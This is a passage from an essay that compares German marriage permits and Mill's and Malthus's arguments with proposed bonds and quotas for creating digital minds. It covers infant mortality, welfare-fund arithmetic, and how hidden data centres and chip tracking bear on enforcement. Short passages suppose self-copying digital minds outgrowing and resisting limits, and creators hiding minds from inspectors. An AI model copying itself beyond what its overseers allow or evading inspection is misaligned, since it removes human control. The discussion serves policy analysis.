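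A marriage permit would not have saved all of those 90. Unmarried mothers were often poor, and many would have stayed poor after marrying. But marriage could have let a couple live together and keep their baby, instead of leaving the mother in service and the child with a series of paid carers. Some disadvantage remained even where neighbours were tolerant. Sumnall notes that in the Gurk valley, children of unmarried mothers could grow up in the farm households where their mothers worked, but often as part of an underclass of servants.

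In the three Württemberg communities, clergy recorded children of unmarried mothers as stillborn about twice as often as other children. Guinnane and Ogilvie think that unmarried women were even more likely than wives to have to work late into pregnancy, and that they gave birth in worse conditions because they were poorer and more isolated.

Some of the gap could come from how people recorded these deaths. Families may have baptized babies who were already dead, because Lutherans believed that unbaptized children did not go to heaven. If unmarried mothers did this less often, the registers would exaggerate the gap. But the gap appears in all three places, so one clergyman's habits are unlikely to explain it.

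Children who survived could feel the effects for the rest of their lives. Many memoirs by Austrians born outside marriage between 1864 and 1928 describe neglect, violence and a sense of belonging nowhere. People with painful memories may have been more likely to write about their birth, so the memoirs cannot show how typical these experiences were.

### Children of couples who passed the test

Many children whose parents had received permission to marry also died young. In Wildberg, Ebhausen and Auingen, up to half of all children died before their fifth birthday. Births outside marriage cannot explain this. If half of all children died and 16 percent of births took place outside marriage, as in Württemberg in the late 1850s, about 40 percent of married couples' children would have died even if every child born outside marriage did.

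The death rate among young children rose in the mid-nineteenth century, while the permit was in force, and fell between 1875 and 1914. This doesn't show that the permit caused the deaths, since much else changed after 1870. But decades of screening couples for property had not made childhood safe. The historian Hans Medick found that by mid-century nearly half of all babies in Laichingen, a weaving village near Auingen, died before their first birthday.

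In the three communities, about a quarter of the babies who died in their first year died in the first week, and half within a month. The most dangerous time to be born was usually late summer or early autumn. Guinnane and Ogilvie attribute this pattern largely to a lack of breastfeeding, because babies fed on substitutes were much more exposed to stomach and bowel infections.

Mothers' work probably made this worse. The seasonal pattern was strongest in Auingen, the most agricultural of the three, where women were busiest in the fields at harvest. The historian David Sabean has argued that changes in farming after 1800 made married women's labour in Württemberg more valuable. An hour spent nursing was then a greater loss to the household, even if it owned land. Guinnane and Ogilvie also raise the possibility that some parents did less than they could to keep babies alive because they already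 had many children, but they do not think the evidence settles this.

These explanations point to a weakness in the proof of means. A couple with a farm or workshop could persuade a council that they would support their children, but running it also took the wife's labour. They could pass the test and still have a baby in August whom the mother had no time to feed. Poor women worked hard too, so property did not necessarily make things worse, but it did not guarantee a mother time with her child.

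The test may still have kept the death rate from being higher. If councils had approved everyone, more very poor couples would have married, and their children might have died more often than those of couples with property. No one can tell how much the screening helped without records of what each couple owned and what happened to their children.

The means test could not have protected children from problems that arose later, because the council assessed a couple before the wedding and the permit did not oblige them to keep their savings or spend them on their children. Afterwards the council had a financial reason to take an interest only if the family might need relief, and a baby who died in its first month cost the community almost nothing. To protect children, someone would have had to find out whether the mother could nurse her baby during the harvest, and help with the work if she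 could not. Checking the couple's property again a few years later would not have achieved this.

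## The principle that a creator must provide, from Mill to digital minds

John Stuart Mill defended the continental marriage laws partly for the sake of the children poor couples might have. In the last chapter of *On Liberty* (1859), he called bringing a human being into existence one of the most responsible actions in life. He thought parents committed a crime against a child if it would not have "at least the ordinary chances of a desirable existence".

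Mill's other ground was the harm to workers. He thought that in a country that was overpopulated or close to it, people who had more than a very small number of children wronged everyone who lived by wages. He held in *The Principles of Political Economy* that average wages depended on how much capital employers had for hiring and how many workers shared it. If employers had £1 million a year to spend on wages, 50,000 workers would earn an average of £20 each, while 60,000 would average less than £17.

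A means test is better suited to protecting children than to protecting wages. A labourer who wanted one child might fail it, while a prosperous farmer could pass and raise ten, most of whom would have to look for work. To protect wages, the state would have to limit the number of births, whoever the parents were.

Mill concluded that the marriage laws "do not exceed the legitimate powers of the state". He thought that people should be free in their own concerns, but that having a child also meant acting for someone else. Malthus, by contrast, would have let a couple marry and bear the consequences.

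Mill left open whether the laws were wise, which he thought depended mainly on local circumstances and feelings. He thought that if most workers came to see large families as a wrong to one another, the law could fairly compel the few who disagreed to limit theirs. He added that no such law would be necessary if women had the same rights of citizenship as men, because wives seldom chose to have too many children and did all the drudgery of raising them.

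Mill took most of his facts about the laws from reports that British diplomats had sent to the Poor Law Commission. The minister in Munich credited Bavaria's law with averting extreme poverty and wrote that officials enforced it strictly everywhere. Mill also quoted the Swiss economist Sismondi, who took the small number of illegitimate children in every country as proof that single people could restrain themselves. Bavaria's many births outside marriage are evidence against Sismondi's claim. Mill could still be right that parents owe a child a fair start, but he had little evidence on whether the laws gave children one.

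### Support for everyone who might be born

Mill also made an argument about public money that is closer to the one about digital minds. He thought no financial sacrifice by the rich was too great to secure enough for everyone already alive, since nobody is responsible for having been born. But he objected to promising the same to every child those people and their descendants might choose to have. He argued that such a promise would let the population grow as fast as it could. Taxes to support the poor would then rise until they took the country's whole income, and nobody would be left to pay for anyone else.

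Mill wrote that a state could guarantee work at good wages to everyone born, but it would then have to make sure "that no person shall be born without its consent". It would need marriage restrictions at least as strict as those in some German states, or severe penalties for people who had children they could not support. He granted that everyone had a right to live, but denied that anyone had a right to create children for other people to support.

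Mill allowed one exception. The Poor Law Commissioners had convinced him that a country could guarantee relief without encouraging births, provided that people disliked the conditions attached to it. A labourer who had to enter a workhouse with his children would share their discomfort, and might consider that before having more. This exception is not much help with digital minds, because a company that created them would not share the conditions of their relief. Harsh conditions would punish the minds and do little to discourage the company.

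### Shulman and Bostrom's case for a bond or a quota

Shulman and Bostrom start from the fact that software is easy to copy. Anyone with the hardware can quickly make an exact copy of a digital mind, and can keep buying hardware as long as the minds earn enough to pay for it. The population of digital minds could therefore grow as much in part of a human lifetime as a human population does over centuries. The copies could also work immediately, whereas a human baby needs years of care.

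If owners keep adding digital minds until the newest earns only what it costs to run, wages fall towards that cost. Humans could not live on so little, and neither could older digital minds that need more hardware to do the same work, so more of both would need support.

Suppose the government uses taxes to pay everyone an equal basic income, and digital minds have at least as strong a claim to it as humans do. Each copy of a digital mind adds a claimant, so the payment soon falls below what a human needs to live. If the government instead spent the money wherever it did the most good, the money could go to digital minds, because the amount that keeps a human alive for a day might keep a much cheaper digital mind alive for a year.

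A government that wants to keep supporting humans must therefore either limit copying or favour humans over digital minds with equal moral status. Shulman and Bostrom mention that the state could limit copying by requiring a creator to post a bond large enough to meet the new mind's needs, or by issuing a fixed quota of permits.

Shulman and Bostrom judge whether such a limit would be fair by asking whether people would accept it for themselves. They imagine that humans could pour garden debris into a machine and get a baby every few minutes. Some people would make enormous numbers of babies they could not support, which would soon bankrupt any welfare system. Shulman and Bostrom expect that human societies would then require bonds or permits. If that would be acceptable for humans, they argue, a similar rule may be acceptable for digital minds. They apply the same reasoning to voting and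 suggest that a person who could duplicate himself might have to share his one vote with his copies, so that nobody could win an election by creating voters.

The test is meant to rule out prejudice. Shulman and Bostrom hold that two beings with the same functions and the same conscious experience have the same moral status, whatever material they run on and however they came to exist. A rule that depends on how fast someone can reproduce could apply to humans and digital minds alike.

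But people can also accept unjust rules for one another. Many educated liberals in nineteenth-century Württemberg thought it reasonable to refuse a factory worker permission to marry. The test can expose a rule we would impose only on machines, but it would miss any injustice we would also impose on other humans.

The garden-debris story also leaves out a difference between parents and companies. In *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, Bostrom and Shulman (2023) point out that firms and states may create minds without the sympathy that parents normally feel. They conclude that the law must prevent the creation of minds that would not have good enough lives, whether because of bad treatment or because of how they are made. A bond could pay for hardware and care, but it could not help a mind whose design makes it miserable whatever it receives.

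They also write that a universal safety net would require rules on reproduction in the short run for digital minds, but only in the very long run for humans. They offer these propositions tentatively and do not fully endorse them.

In *Futures with Digital Minds*, Caviola and Saad (2025) surveyed 67 experts, asking them to assume that the first digital mind would be a machine-learning system created by 2040. The median estimate was that within five years of its creation, digital minds would together have as much capacity for well-being and suffering as a billion humans. Most of the experts expected companies to be the main producers. Caviola and Saad warn that the survey probably overrepresented people who consider digital minds likely or important, so the estimate is better evidence of what those people expect than of what will happen.

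### A public fund and a bond in numbers

Suppose a public fund has 1,000,000 to spend each year and supports 1,000 humans, who get 1,000 each. Digital minds then start to appear, and the number of claimants doubles every month. After ten months there are 1,024,000 claimants, and each gets about 0.98 a year. A human population growing by 1 percent a year would need about 700 years to grow by the same factor.

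Unequal payments can also be fair. *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds'* points out that many countries pay disabled people benefits that others do not get, and few people consider this unfair. If humans need more to survive, a government could pay them more without discriminating against digital minds.

This is a good objection, but it only delays the problem. Suppose a human needs 500 a year and a digital mind needs 10:

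| Doublings | Claimants | Equal payment to each | Cost of giving each what it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 500,000 |
| 1 | 2,000 | 500 | 510,000 |
| 2 | 4,000 | 250 | 530,000 |
| 5 | 32,000 | 31.25 | 810,000 |
| 6 | 64,000 | 15.63 | 1,130,000 |
| 10 | 1,024,000 | 0.98 | 10,730,000 |

With equal payments, humans no longer have enough to live on after two doublings. If everyone instead gets what they need, the fund runs out at the sixth doubling. At one doubling a month, paying by need gives the government four more months.

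A bond limits copying because the creator has to find new capital for every copy. To pay for a mind's upkeep indefinitely out of interest, the bond must equal the yearly upkeep divided by the yearly return. At an upkeep of 10 and a return of 5 percent, that is 10 ÷ 0.05, or 200. A creator with 1,000,000 could therefore make at most 5,000 minds. The 1,023,000 digital minds in the last row of the table would require bonds worth 204.6 million. The public fund would still have only its original 1,000 claimants and could keep paying them 1,000 each.

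This works only if upkeep and returns stay as they were when the creator posted the bond:

| Yearly upkeep | Return | Bond needed | How long a bond of 200 lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5% | 200 | Indefinitely |
| 15 | 5% | 300 | About 22 years |
| 10 | 2% | 500 | About 26 years |
| 15 | 2% | 750 | About 16 years |

Steady changes in cost matter even more. If upkeep starts at 10 a year and rises by 3 percent annually, and the return is 5 percent, the bond must be 10 ÷ (0.05 − 0.03), or 500. If upkeep rises by 5 percent a year, the same rate as the return, no sum is large enough. If it falls by 3 percent a year, a bond of 125 is enough.

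Shulman and Bostrom think hardware for a digital mind will probably become much cheaper than supporting a human body. One objection to their paper is that they give little evidence for this beyond the expectation that computing costs will keep falling. Computing has been getting cheaper for decades, so falling upkeep is a reasonable guess, but electricity or land could become scarcer if the number of minds grew quickly. A regulator could require creators to add money when costs rise, but the mind would then depend on its creator staying solvent, which is the risk a bond is supposed to remove.

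The regulator would also have to decide how fast the mind should run. Running a mind twice as fast takes close to twice the hardware, so its upkeep would be about 20 and its bond about 400. A creator could halve both by running the mind at the original speed, but the mind would have only half as much experience per calendar year.

How long the creator must provide matters even more. Suppose a company makes 1,000 copies of a mind, has them work for an hour and deletes them. If upkeep is 10 a year each, supporting all of them for that hour costs a little over 1. Bonds to support them indefinitely would cost 200,000. Shulman and Bostrom expect economic pressure to favor deleting minds often and replacing them with newer versions, so many creators would want the cheaper rule, which requires support only until deletion.

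*AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (2026) suggests that continued existence will be a fundamental right of AI persons, like the right to life for humans. If so, a company could not end its duty by deleting the copies. But the paper treats being active in the world as a lesser right, which the law can restrict after due process, and it does not necessarily endorse a right to economic support. A creator might then have to pay only to store an inactive mind. Storage would probably cost far less than 10 a year, so the bond could be small, though the mind might never run again.

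Copies also make it unclear whom to count. *Comment on "Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society"* criticizes Bostrom and Shulman's list as too anthropomorphic, and requiring one bond for each offspring is open to the same criticism. Shulman and Bostrom note that an exact copy might be a new person or another instance of the same one. In the later propositions, they hold that two runs of a program produce twice as much experience as one, but also that related copies might share rights and responsibilities. Since each running copy needs its own hardware, charging by the amount of computing would avoid some of this difficulty.

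### Reproductive liberty

Most people think adults should not have to buy permission to have a child. Shulman and Bostrom accept that limits on copying would infringe reproductive liberty if a government applied them to humans as they are now, but argue that this liberty is tolerable partly because humans reproduce slowly. In their 2023 propositions, they compare such limits with campaign finance laws, which can restrict billionaires' spending on political speech to keep them from drowning out everyone else.

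Mill would reply that nobody's liberty includes the power to give someone else a wretched life. This is convincing when the creator is a company, which loses only some profit if it cannot make another copy, but less so when a digital mind wants to copy itself for reasons like a human parent's.

For a mind whose wages barely exceed its upkeep, the bond could amount to a ban. Mill observed of taxes on alcohol that every increase in cost is a prohibition for people who cannot afford the higher price. If the mind saved 1 unit a year at a return of 5 percent, it would need about 49 years to save the 200 units for a bond, and the wait would feel far longer if it ran faster than a human brain. A wealthy company could post thousands of bonds on the same day. The rule would then leave most reproduction to the creators whom Bostrom and Shulman trust least to care about their offspring.

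A quota that gave every mind the same number of permits, which could not be sold, would treat rich and poor alike. It would also protect wages better than a bond requirement, under which a company with enough capital could post a million bonds and flood the labour market. But a quota would not make creators set money aside, so a poor creator's child would need public support. A government that wanted both to limit numbers and to fund upkeep would probably need both permits and bonds.

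The economist Robin Hanson rejects strong limits on reproduction. In *dont enslave digital minds*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, he criticizes people who want to limit the reproduction of everything to prevent strong selection pressures, and who "somehow expect governments to manage this well". His doubt about governments counts more against a quota than against a bond, because under a bond officials set the price of creating a mind but let creators decide how many to create. But without any limit, either some minds will go without support or someone other than their creators will have to pay for them.

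### Equal treatment

A human child whose parents go bankrupt can still get public support, but a digital mind that had only its bond would have no such protection. Even if the law required every creator who could reproduce that fast to post a bond, the minds they created would in practice have fewer rights than humans.

*Artificial Persons* (2026) strengthens this objection. It builds on the philosopher John Rawls's view that people are owed justice because they can act on fair terms of cooperation and form their own idea of a good life. It argues that an AI system could have both capacities without being able to feel anything. Humans would then owe such a system a fair share of what it helped produce, on the same basis as other citizens. A bond covering only its upkeep could be much less than that share.

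One answer is to draw on the bond first and use public relief to cover any shortfall, so that a digital mind does not suffer when its creator has posted too little. Mill proposed something similar for education. If a parent did not provide it, he thought the state should see that the child got it, "at the charge, as far as possible, of the parent".

But this again puts public funds at risk. If upkeep rose from 10 to 15, each of the 1,023,000 minds in the example would be short by 5 a year, for a total of about 5.1 million a year, more than five times what the public fund has to spend. To keep the guarantee affordable, the regulator would have to demand bonds well above the expected cost, which would exclude even more creators.

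Bostrom and Shulman answer the charge of discrimination differently. They write that two beings can have the same moral status without anyone having a duty to treat them the same in every respect. Because digital minds are easier to copy, they may need different rules on reproduction from otherwise equivalent biological minds. That justifies a special rule for the creator, but it gives much less reason to weaken the copy's claims, since the copy did not choose how it came into existence. Bostrom and Shulman do suggest one case of weaker claims, in which a government might limit the political power of illegally mass-produced copies to remove the incentive to make them. Such copies would be penalized for what their creators did, as children would be under Malthus's rule.

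### Other conditions on creating digital minds

In 2025, Caviola and Saad knew of no government or international body with a plan for digital minds. *Ten arguments for digital minds governance*, a post on the blog Meditations on Digital Minds, also describes such governance as something that does not yet exist. Recent proposals focus mostly on whether to create digital minds and how to treat them, and less on who should pay for their upkeep.

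*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) suggests that sentient digital minds should, at a minimum, be designed so that they can express their interests freely and accurately, refuse tasks for good reasons, and say that they want to leave their circumstances. The paper also considers a right to leave permanently, so that nobody could reload a saved copy of a mind that had objected to being reloaded. These rules address harms that a bond could not prevent, but they would not keep the hardware running if the owner went out of business.

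*Provisionally Preventive Digital Minds Governance*, also on Meditations on Digital Minds, instead favours preventing the creation of digital minds while certain conditions hold. *Does preventive digital minds governance require a ban*, a 2026 post on the same blog, argues that prevention does not require a ban and lists milder measures. Governments could tax AI systems according to how many signs of moral status they show. They could also require a licence for systems that probably have moral status, and grant it only if the developer lets the systems end interactions, preserves their weights (the numbers that store what a model has learned) and interviews them about their welfare.

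A tax would discourage creation much as a bond would, but the government would receive the money and the mind would have no claim to it. Both would also give developers a reason to hide the signs that evaluators look for. In the example, a company that passed off its 1,023,000 minds as ordinary software would avoid posting 204.6 million. The post calls for measures against such evasion. Bostrom and Shulman go further and argue that society must be able to monitor any privately owned computer capable of running a digital mind. They suggest that a digital inspector could search such a computer, report any crime and then discard its memory of everything else.

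The post's proposal for liability and compulsory insurance comes closest to a bond. Developers would pay penalties if they mistreated digital minds, and would have to carry insurance. If insurers also covered minds whose creators stopped supporting them, the cost could be much lower than that of a full bond. Suppose one mind in 50 needs the insurer to pay 200 for its upkeep. Ignoring the insurer's expenses and profit, a single premium of 4 per mind would cover the risk, and many more creators could afford that.

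The calculation assumes that minds lose their support independently, as most house fires happen independently. But a better model could make every copy of an older model unprofitable in the same week. An insurer that had collected a premium of 4 on each of 1,023,000 identical minds would have about 4.1 million and could owe 204.6 million.

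## Which historical findings carry over to digital minds

Bostrom (2004), in *The Future of Human Evolution*, comes close to comparing digital minds with Malthus's poor. He argues that a government would very quickly go bankrupt if it guaranteed a minimum income to all uploads (software copies of human brains) and let them copy themselves freely. Even if humans spread through space in every direction at the speed of light, their resources would grow only with the square of time, while the number of uploads could double every few days.

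Bostrom cites the 1803 edition of Malthus's *Essay* only to show that Malthus was less gloomy than people suppose. He does not mention that edition's cut-off rule or the German marriage permits, and nobody else seems to have compared either with rules for digital minds. Any comparison therefore has to start from the historical evidence, some of which carries over to digital minds much better than the rest.

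### Controlling weddings and controlling computers

Marriage permits let councils control weddings, but couples could have children without marrying. A digital mind, by contrast, cannot think or feel until someone runs it on a computer. If the law required a bond before anyone ran one, creators could avoid it only by hiding the computer or using one abroad.

Rules on AI computing have applied to training. The European Union's AI Act places additional duties on developers who use more than 10^25 calculations to train a model, and an American order, since revoked, required developers to report models trained with more than 10^26. *Beyond Training* (Ansari 2026) points out that neither placed any duty on running a model afterwards.

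A bond that applied only to training would have the same weakness as the marriage permit, on a much larger scale. A developer trains a model once and can then run as many copies as the hardware allows. Some of the experts Caviola and Saad surveyed expected that a developer with enough computing power to train a digital mind would fairly quickly run thousands or millions of copies. Bostrom and Shulman allow for this by counting both the original developer and anyone who starts a particular copy as its creators. Both would have a duty to consider the copy's welfare.

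Running models is harder to control than training them, because few cloud customers train large models, whereas running them involves huge numbers of small requests, many automated. Monitoring those requests also intrudes more on users' privacy. Ansari assessed twenty ways to control how models are run and found that fifteen could use technology already in commercial use. Cloud companies, for instance, could check their customers' identities and keep records, as banks do. But Ansari rated none of the twenty as adequate against a technically capable state that runs the models itself.

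Most controls built into chips are likewise designed to monitor training, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026). Inspectors can currently tell training a model from running one by the pattern of calculations, but this may become harder as the two grow more alike.

### How small a hidden data centre could be

Villagers easily noticed a pregnancy or a new household, but people outside the building that houses a digital mind would see no sign of it, so inspectors would have to look for the hardware.

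To estimate roughly how many minds they might miss, suppose a human-like mind needs about 10^15 calculations a second. Some of Caviola and Saad's respondents used this figure, and the economist Robin Hanson used a similar one in his essay *If Uploads Come First* (1994). One H100, a widely used AI chip, can do about that many, so each chip might run one mind at human speed. The physical details in the table come from *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026).

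| H100 chips or equivalent | Power | What someone outside could see | Human-like minds it might run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers, unusual for such a small building | 10,000 |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Cooling units like those at hospitals and hotels | 1,000 |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Ordinary air conditioning on a 12-metre container | 100 |

Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellites and other methods can find most sites with 10,000 chips or more, but that smaller sites are much harder to find. One program for recognizing data centres in satellite images found every site above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four below. The threshold rests on that single analysis, and intelligence agencies may be able to do better. However, Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out a deliberately hidden site with between 10,000 and 100,000 chips.

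The power supply would not necessarily reveal such a site. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) calculates that 100,000 H100s use about 130 megawatts and notes that some naval reactors produce that much, so a government could power a large site without using the grid. The amount of work chips do per watt also increases by a factor of about 1.6 each year. At that rate, five years from now a 1-megawatt site could do the work that takes 10 megawatts today.

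Tracking chips from the factory looks more promising than searching for buildings. One company, TSMC, makes almost all advanced chips, and only three companies make the high-bandwidth memory these chips need. If inspectors tracked every new chip, they would only have to search for those already sold. The research group Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of 20.2 million AI chips to their owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work would leave about a million unaccounted for, which might be enough for a million minds. Their estimate excludes the graphics chips in home computers.

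The shortage of cottages in England is the closest historical parallel to tracking computer chips. It seems to have reduced births only slightly, perhaps because families could share a cottage. Digital minds could likewise share a chip by running more slowly, so controlling hardware would limit total computing more reliably than it would limit the number of minds.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests borrowing a method from nuclear inspections, in which officials check a building's design for hidden rooms. Inspectors would also need access to the computers they found, because a computer in plain view could be running undeclared minds. Bostrom and Shulman warn that wider use of cryptography could make some activities easier to hide.

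### Expected earnings and money in hand

Councils had to predict a couple's earnings decades ahead. A bond would spare officials this task, but they would still have to estimate the cost of a mind's upkeep.

Lawmakers may have reason not to accept a mind's expected wages in place of a deposit, because copying could drive those wages down. Hanson describes an upload who works as a contract lawyer and is considering making a copy. The copy might start with savings, or with debt if someone lent it the money for its hardware. Even in debt, it could find life worth living if its wages covered its needs and the repayments. But Hanson expects copying to continue until wages fall close to the lowest that any such lawyer would accept.

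A wage test is even less reliable for digital minds than it was for couples, because many copies can enter the same trade at once. One more married mason in Kiebingen hardly changed what masons earned. Suppose each copy needs 15 a year for upkeep and loan repayments, and contract lawyers earn 20. Each application looks safe by itself, but if officials approve 100,000 in a week and the wage drops to 12, none of the copies can cover its costs.

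Hanson writes that a copy might be "evicted" from its brain and body if it ran out of money. He expects competition to favour minds that are not greatly bothered by this. A mind that accepts deletion calmly may still lose a life worth having, so its consent would be a poor substitute for a deposit.

A deposit would also leave officials less room for prejudice. The council of Schalkhausen ignored the means test in Leonhard Büttner's case, but a registrar who only had to confirm that the money had arrived could not easily do the same, unless the law added vague conditions such as good character.

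### Officials with something to lose

A government that owed digital minds a basic income would have the same reason to refuse applications as the councils that paid for relief did. Its voters might also want to keep out competitors for their jobs. Hanson predicted a strong political reaction against wage competition from "machine-people" with strange values.

But governments might approve too many. Caviola and Saad asked where digital minds would be produced ten years after the first one, and the median answers were 40 percent in the United States and 30 percent in China. Both governments could gain tax revenue and power from the industry, while the minds would suffer much of the harm from a careless approval.

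A company could create digital minds for a busy period and leave the public to support them afterwards. England's farmers, who left other ratepayers to help support their labourers in winter, are a better precedent for this than Germany's councils. The finding that decision-makers protect their own interests therefore carries over, but those interests could favour creating too many minds as well as too few.

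A bond would reduce both problems. Approvals would cost the public less, so officials would have less reason to refuse them, and companies would find it harder to pass the cost of their workforce to taxpayers. Established companies might still lobby for strict conditions to keep out smaller rivals, much as guilds in Württemberg secured monopolies.

### Penalties for the creator or for the mind

Malthus's cut-off rule would have punished children for their parents' decision to marry. A digital version would deny support to any mind created after a certain date or without permission. The objection to punishing children applies equally to these minds, because they would have had no more part in the decision to create them than a baby has in its parents' decision to marry. A bond instead places the cost on the creator.

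The cut-off rule would also deter companies less than it would deter parents, because a company may lack the parental affection on which Malthus relied. If a company can delete its minds or abandon them without paying, the threat of leaving them without support gives it little reason to create fewer.

Public sympathy might protect digital minds less than it protected children, because a digital mind's distress would be much less visible than a family's hunger. Most of Caviola and Saad's respondents expected the public to underestimate how much digital minds could suffer or benefit.

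Surveys cited in *Digital Minds*, by Mogensen, Saad and Butlin, show that American opinion on how to treat sentient AI systems is mixed. In one, only about a third of respondents favoured legal personhood for such systems, while in another, 71 percent thought they should be treated with respect. But many people who think animals matter still buy meat from factory farms, so a cruel rule for digital minds could last longer than Britain's two-child limit did.

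A bond law would still need penalties for creators who ignored it. If officials deleted unlawful copies, they would be punishing the minds rather than the creators. Fining creators would be fairer, but the money might be gone by the time officials found them. English parishes had the same problem with unmarried fathers. Bostrom and Shulman give another reason to pursue creators. Someone could make a group of minds willing to sacrifice themselves for a shared goal, and threats against individual minds would not deter them.

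The historical record supports collecting money early, but it contains no full trial of a bond, because neither the bastardy bond nor the proof of means made anyone hand over money in advance. The case for a bond therefore rests more on the failures of the other methods than on any known success of bonds.

### Checking on a mind after its creation

Many children in Württemberg died young even though their parents had passed a council's test. A bond could fail similarly, since money for a mind's hardware would not stop its owner from mistreating it. Bostrom and Shulman suggest that digital minds may need something like the services that protect human children from abuse, because an owner could harm them invisibly inside a computer.

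Such a service would have some advantages over a village council. It could keep a continuous record of how a mind was treated, and it could sometimes restore a saved copy after a disaster, whereas a parish could not bring back a dead child. Restoring a copy would not undo any suffering, however. Bostrom and Shulman recommend storing enough information about today's most advanced AI systems to rebuild them later, and they think spending about 0.1 percent of a system's running costs on this might be reasonable.

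Inspections would have to be frequent, though. Shulman and Bostrom think digital minds could run thousands of times faster than humans. For a mind running 1,000 times faster, a month between inspections would feel like 83 years. In Württemberg too, an annual visit would have come too late for the many babies who died within weeks of birth.

Mogensen and colleagues suggest that a digital mind's treatment in training, before its release, could be the main influence on its welfare, because training uses so much computing. Most of Caviola and Saad's respondents disagreed, and their median estimate was that 10 percent of digital minds' welfare would occur before release. This uncertainty is a good reason to begin inspections during training, which a rule limited to finished products would not cover.

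Suffering would also be harder to recognize in a digital mind. Anyone can recognize a starving child, but few scientific theories of pleasant and unpleasant experience are precise enough to apply to an AI system. Asking the mind would help only if it could answer honestly and freely. Bostrom and Shulman warn that a developer could engineer a mind to consent to bad treatment, and Hanson notes that torturing an upload might leave no physical trace. Frequent checks would therefore detect neglected hardware much more reliably than suffering.

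### What could happen when a rule begins or ends

Repealing a strict rule on digital minds would probably cause a surge in copying, just as ending Württemberg's marriage permit requirement caused a brief surge in weddings. But the surge in copying could be far larger and might not subside as the one in weddings did.

A village's backlog of couples waiting to marry was limited to people already alive, and each couple needed only one wedding. Any children they had afterwards took months to arrive. Creators of digital minds would not face these limits. They could copy the same mind repeatedly until they ran out of hardware or the copies stopped being worth their cost.

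Technology would also keep improving while the rule was in force. Hanson argues that if politicians delay uploads, computers will be cheaper by the time they allow them, which will make the change more sudden. If the number of minds that the world's computers could run tripled every year, they could run 243 times as many after five years of strict limits.

He adds that delay could increase inequality. If hardware is cheap enough, billions of copies of the first few dozen uploads might take almost all the jobs before anyone else could compete. This is a reason to relax a strict rule gradually, although Württemberg's experience offers only limited support for doing so. Its government began easing the marriage rules in 1862, and weddings still surged after the final repeal.

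A bond should leave a smaller backlog than a ban because creators who could afford it would not have to wait. If hardware became cheaper and officials lowered the bond, more creators could afford it each year. Repeal would then mainly release demand from those who still could not.

The speed of copying also matters before a rule takes effect. Malthus proposed a year's notice, during which a couple could marry but could hardly have more than one child. If owners doubled the number of digital minds every month, 1,000 minds would become about four million in a year. Lawmakers would probably have to choose between giving very short notice and applying the bond to minds that already existed.

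### Companies and the desire for copies

The marriage permit worked against sexual desire. Many couples whom councils refused had children anyway, despite short jail terms and the threat of poverty. Making a million copies of a digital mind is a more deliberate act, because someone has to obtain the hardware, pay for electricity and start the software. A digital rule should therefore be easier to obey than a ban on having children outside marriage.

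Companies are also easier to regulate than couples, since they have accounts that auditors can examine and assets that courts can seize. In Caviola and Saad's survey of experts, the median estimate was that companies would produce 65 percent of digital minds, governments 15 percent, and universities and open-source developers 5 percent each. The other producers could still make a great many minds.

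A village couple might not plan a pregnancy, but they would soon know about it. Creators of digital minds, however, may know what software they are running without knowing that it is a mind. Even a law-abiding company would not think to post a bond for minds it created by accident. The experts' median estimate was that humans would create 37 percent of digital minds intentionally, though one large group expected almost none and another expected most or all.

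The absence of sexual desire might also matter less over time. Bostrom points out that most people do not try to have as many children as possible. Few men, for example, donate to sperm banks as often as they can. But if digital minds could copy themselves freely, those that most wanted copies would soon make up most of the population. Hanson expects lenders to speed this up by seeking minds willing to work for very little. So a rule that was easy to enforce against the first companies could face much more resistance from the minds they created, unless it also limited the minds' own copying.

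### Cheap copies and open borders

Marriage permits could reduce births even though many couples evaded them, because each couple had only a few children. Digital copying would make small failures of enforcement much more serious. Suppose one in every 100 digital minds is unlawful, and someone doubles the number of unlawful minds every month while the number of lawful ones stays constant. After seven months there would be 128 unlawful minds for every 99 lawful ones. A shortage of hardware could stop the doubling earlier, which is another reason to track chips.

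Unlawful copies might also fare worse than lawful ones. Hanson imagines pirates stealing a single copy of an upload and turning it into millions of slaves in hidden places. A rule that led some creators to work in secret could leave the minds they made without a bond or an inspector. Children whose parents could not marry were in a similar position, although councils knew that those children existed.

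Moving abroad would also be easier. Tyrolean couples had to travel to Rome to marry, but a company could send a digital mind to another country over a network in minutes. Hanson expects that if one country bans uploads, another will develop them. Bostrom argues that a country that restrained its own digital population would eventually lose out to less scrupulous rivals, so only a worldwide authority could control the process in the long run.

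The history gives some reason to think that local rules need not fail so completely. Württemberg kept its marriage permit for decades although people could marry freely in Prussia, partly because most couples could not easily leave their home, work and right to poor relief. Digital minds have fewer such ties, but their owners still need customers. A country with a large market could require companies to post a bond for every foreign mind whose services they sold there. This would not protect minds that worked only for customers elsewhere, and officials might struggle to tell how many minds had produced a service.

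By the experts' median estimates, an agreement between the United States and China would cover about 70 percent of production. Some respondents thought companies might move production to countries with cheaper energy or looser rules, or to the oceans or space. Bostrom and Shulman also prefer joint action, because they worry that if only the most ethically concerned countries or companies accept heavy burdens, they will fall behind and lose their influence over how others treat digital minds.

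### Systems that may not have interests

People disagree about whether any computer can suffer, whereas nobody in Württemberg doubted that a baby could. Mogensen and colleagues note that some theories of consciousness rule out digital minds, while others allow them. In 2023 the philosopher David Chalmers suggested that the language models of the time had roughly a 5 to 10 percent chance of being conscious, and that the chance for systems built over the following decade might be 25 percent or more.

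A bond law would have to specify how likely a system must be to be conscious before the law applies. If it covered only systems that were almost certainly conscious, companies could create many minds without providing for them. If it covered any system with a slight chance of consciousness, creators might have to set aside money for huge numbers of programs that needed nothing. Mogensen and colleagues warn about errors in both directions, and add that giving moral consideration to the most advanced systems could make it harder to keep them safe.

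One approach is to examine how a system works, looking for features that scientific theories associate with consciousness. This is better than relying on its statements about itself, but the theories disagree about which features matter. Mogensen and colleagues mention that building each system with either all of the proposed features or none of them would reduce the number of doubtful cases. A bond would encourage companies to choose none wherever they could do without a conscious system. If the list of features is right, they would then create fewer minds that need support.
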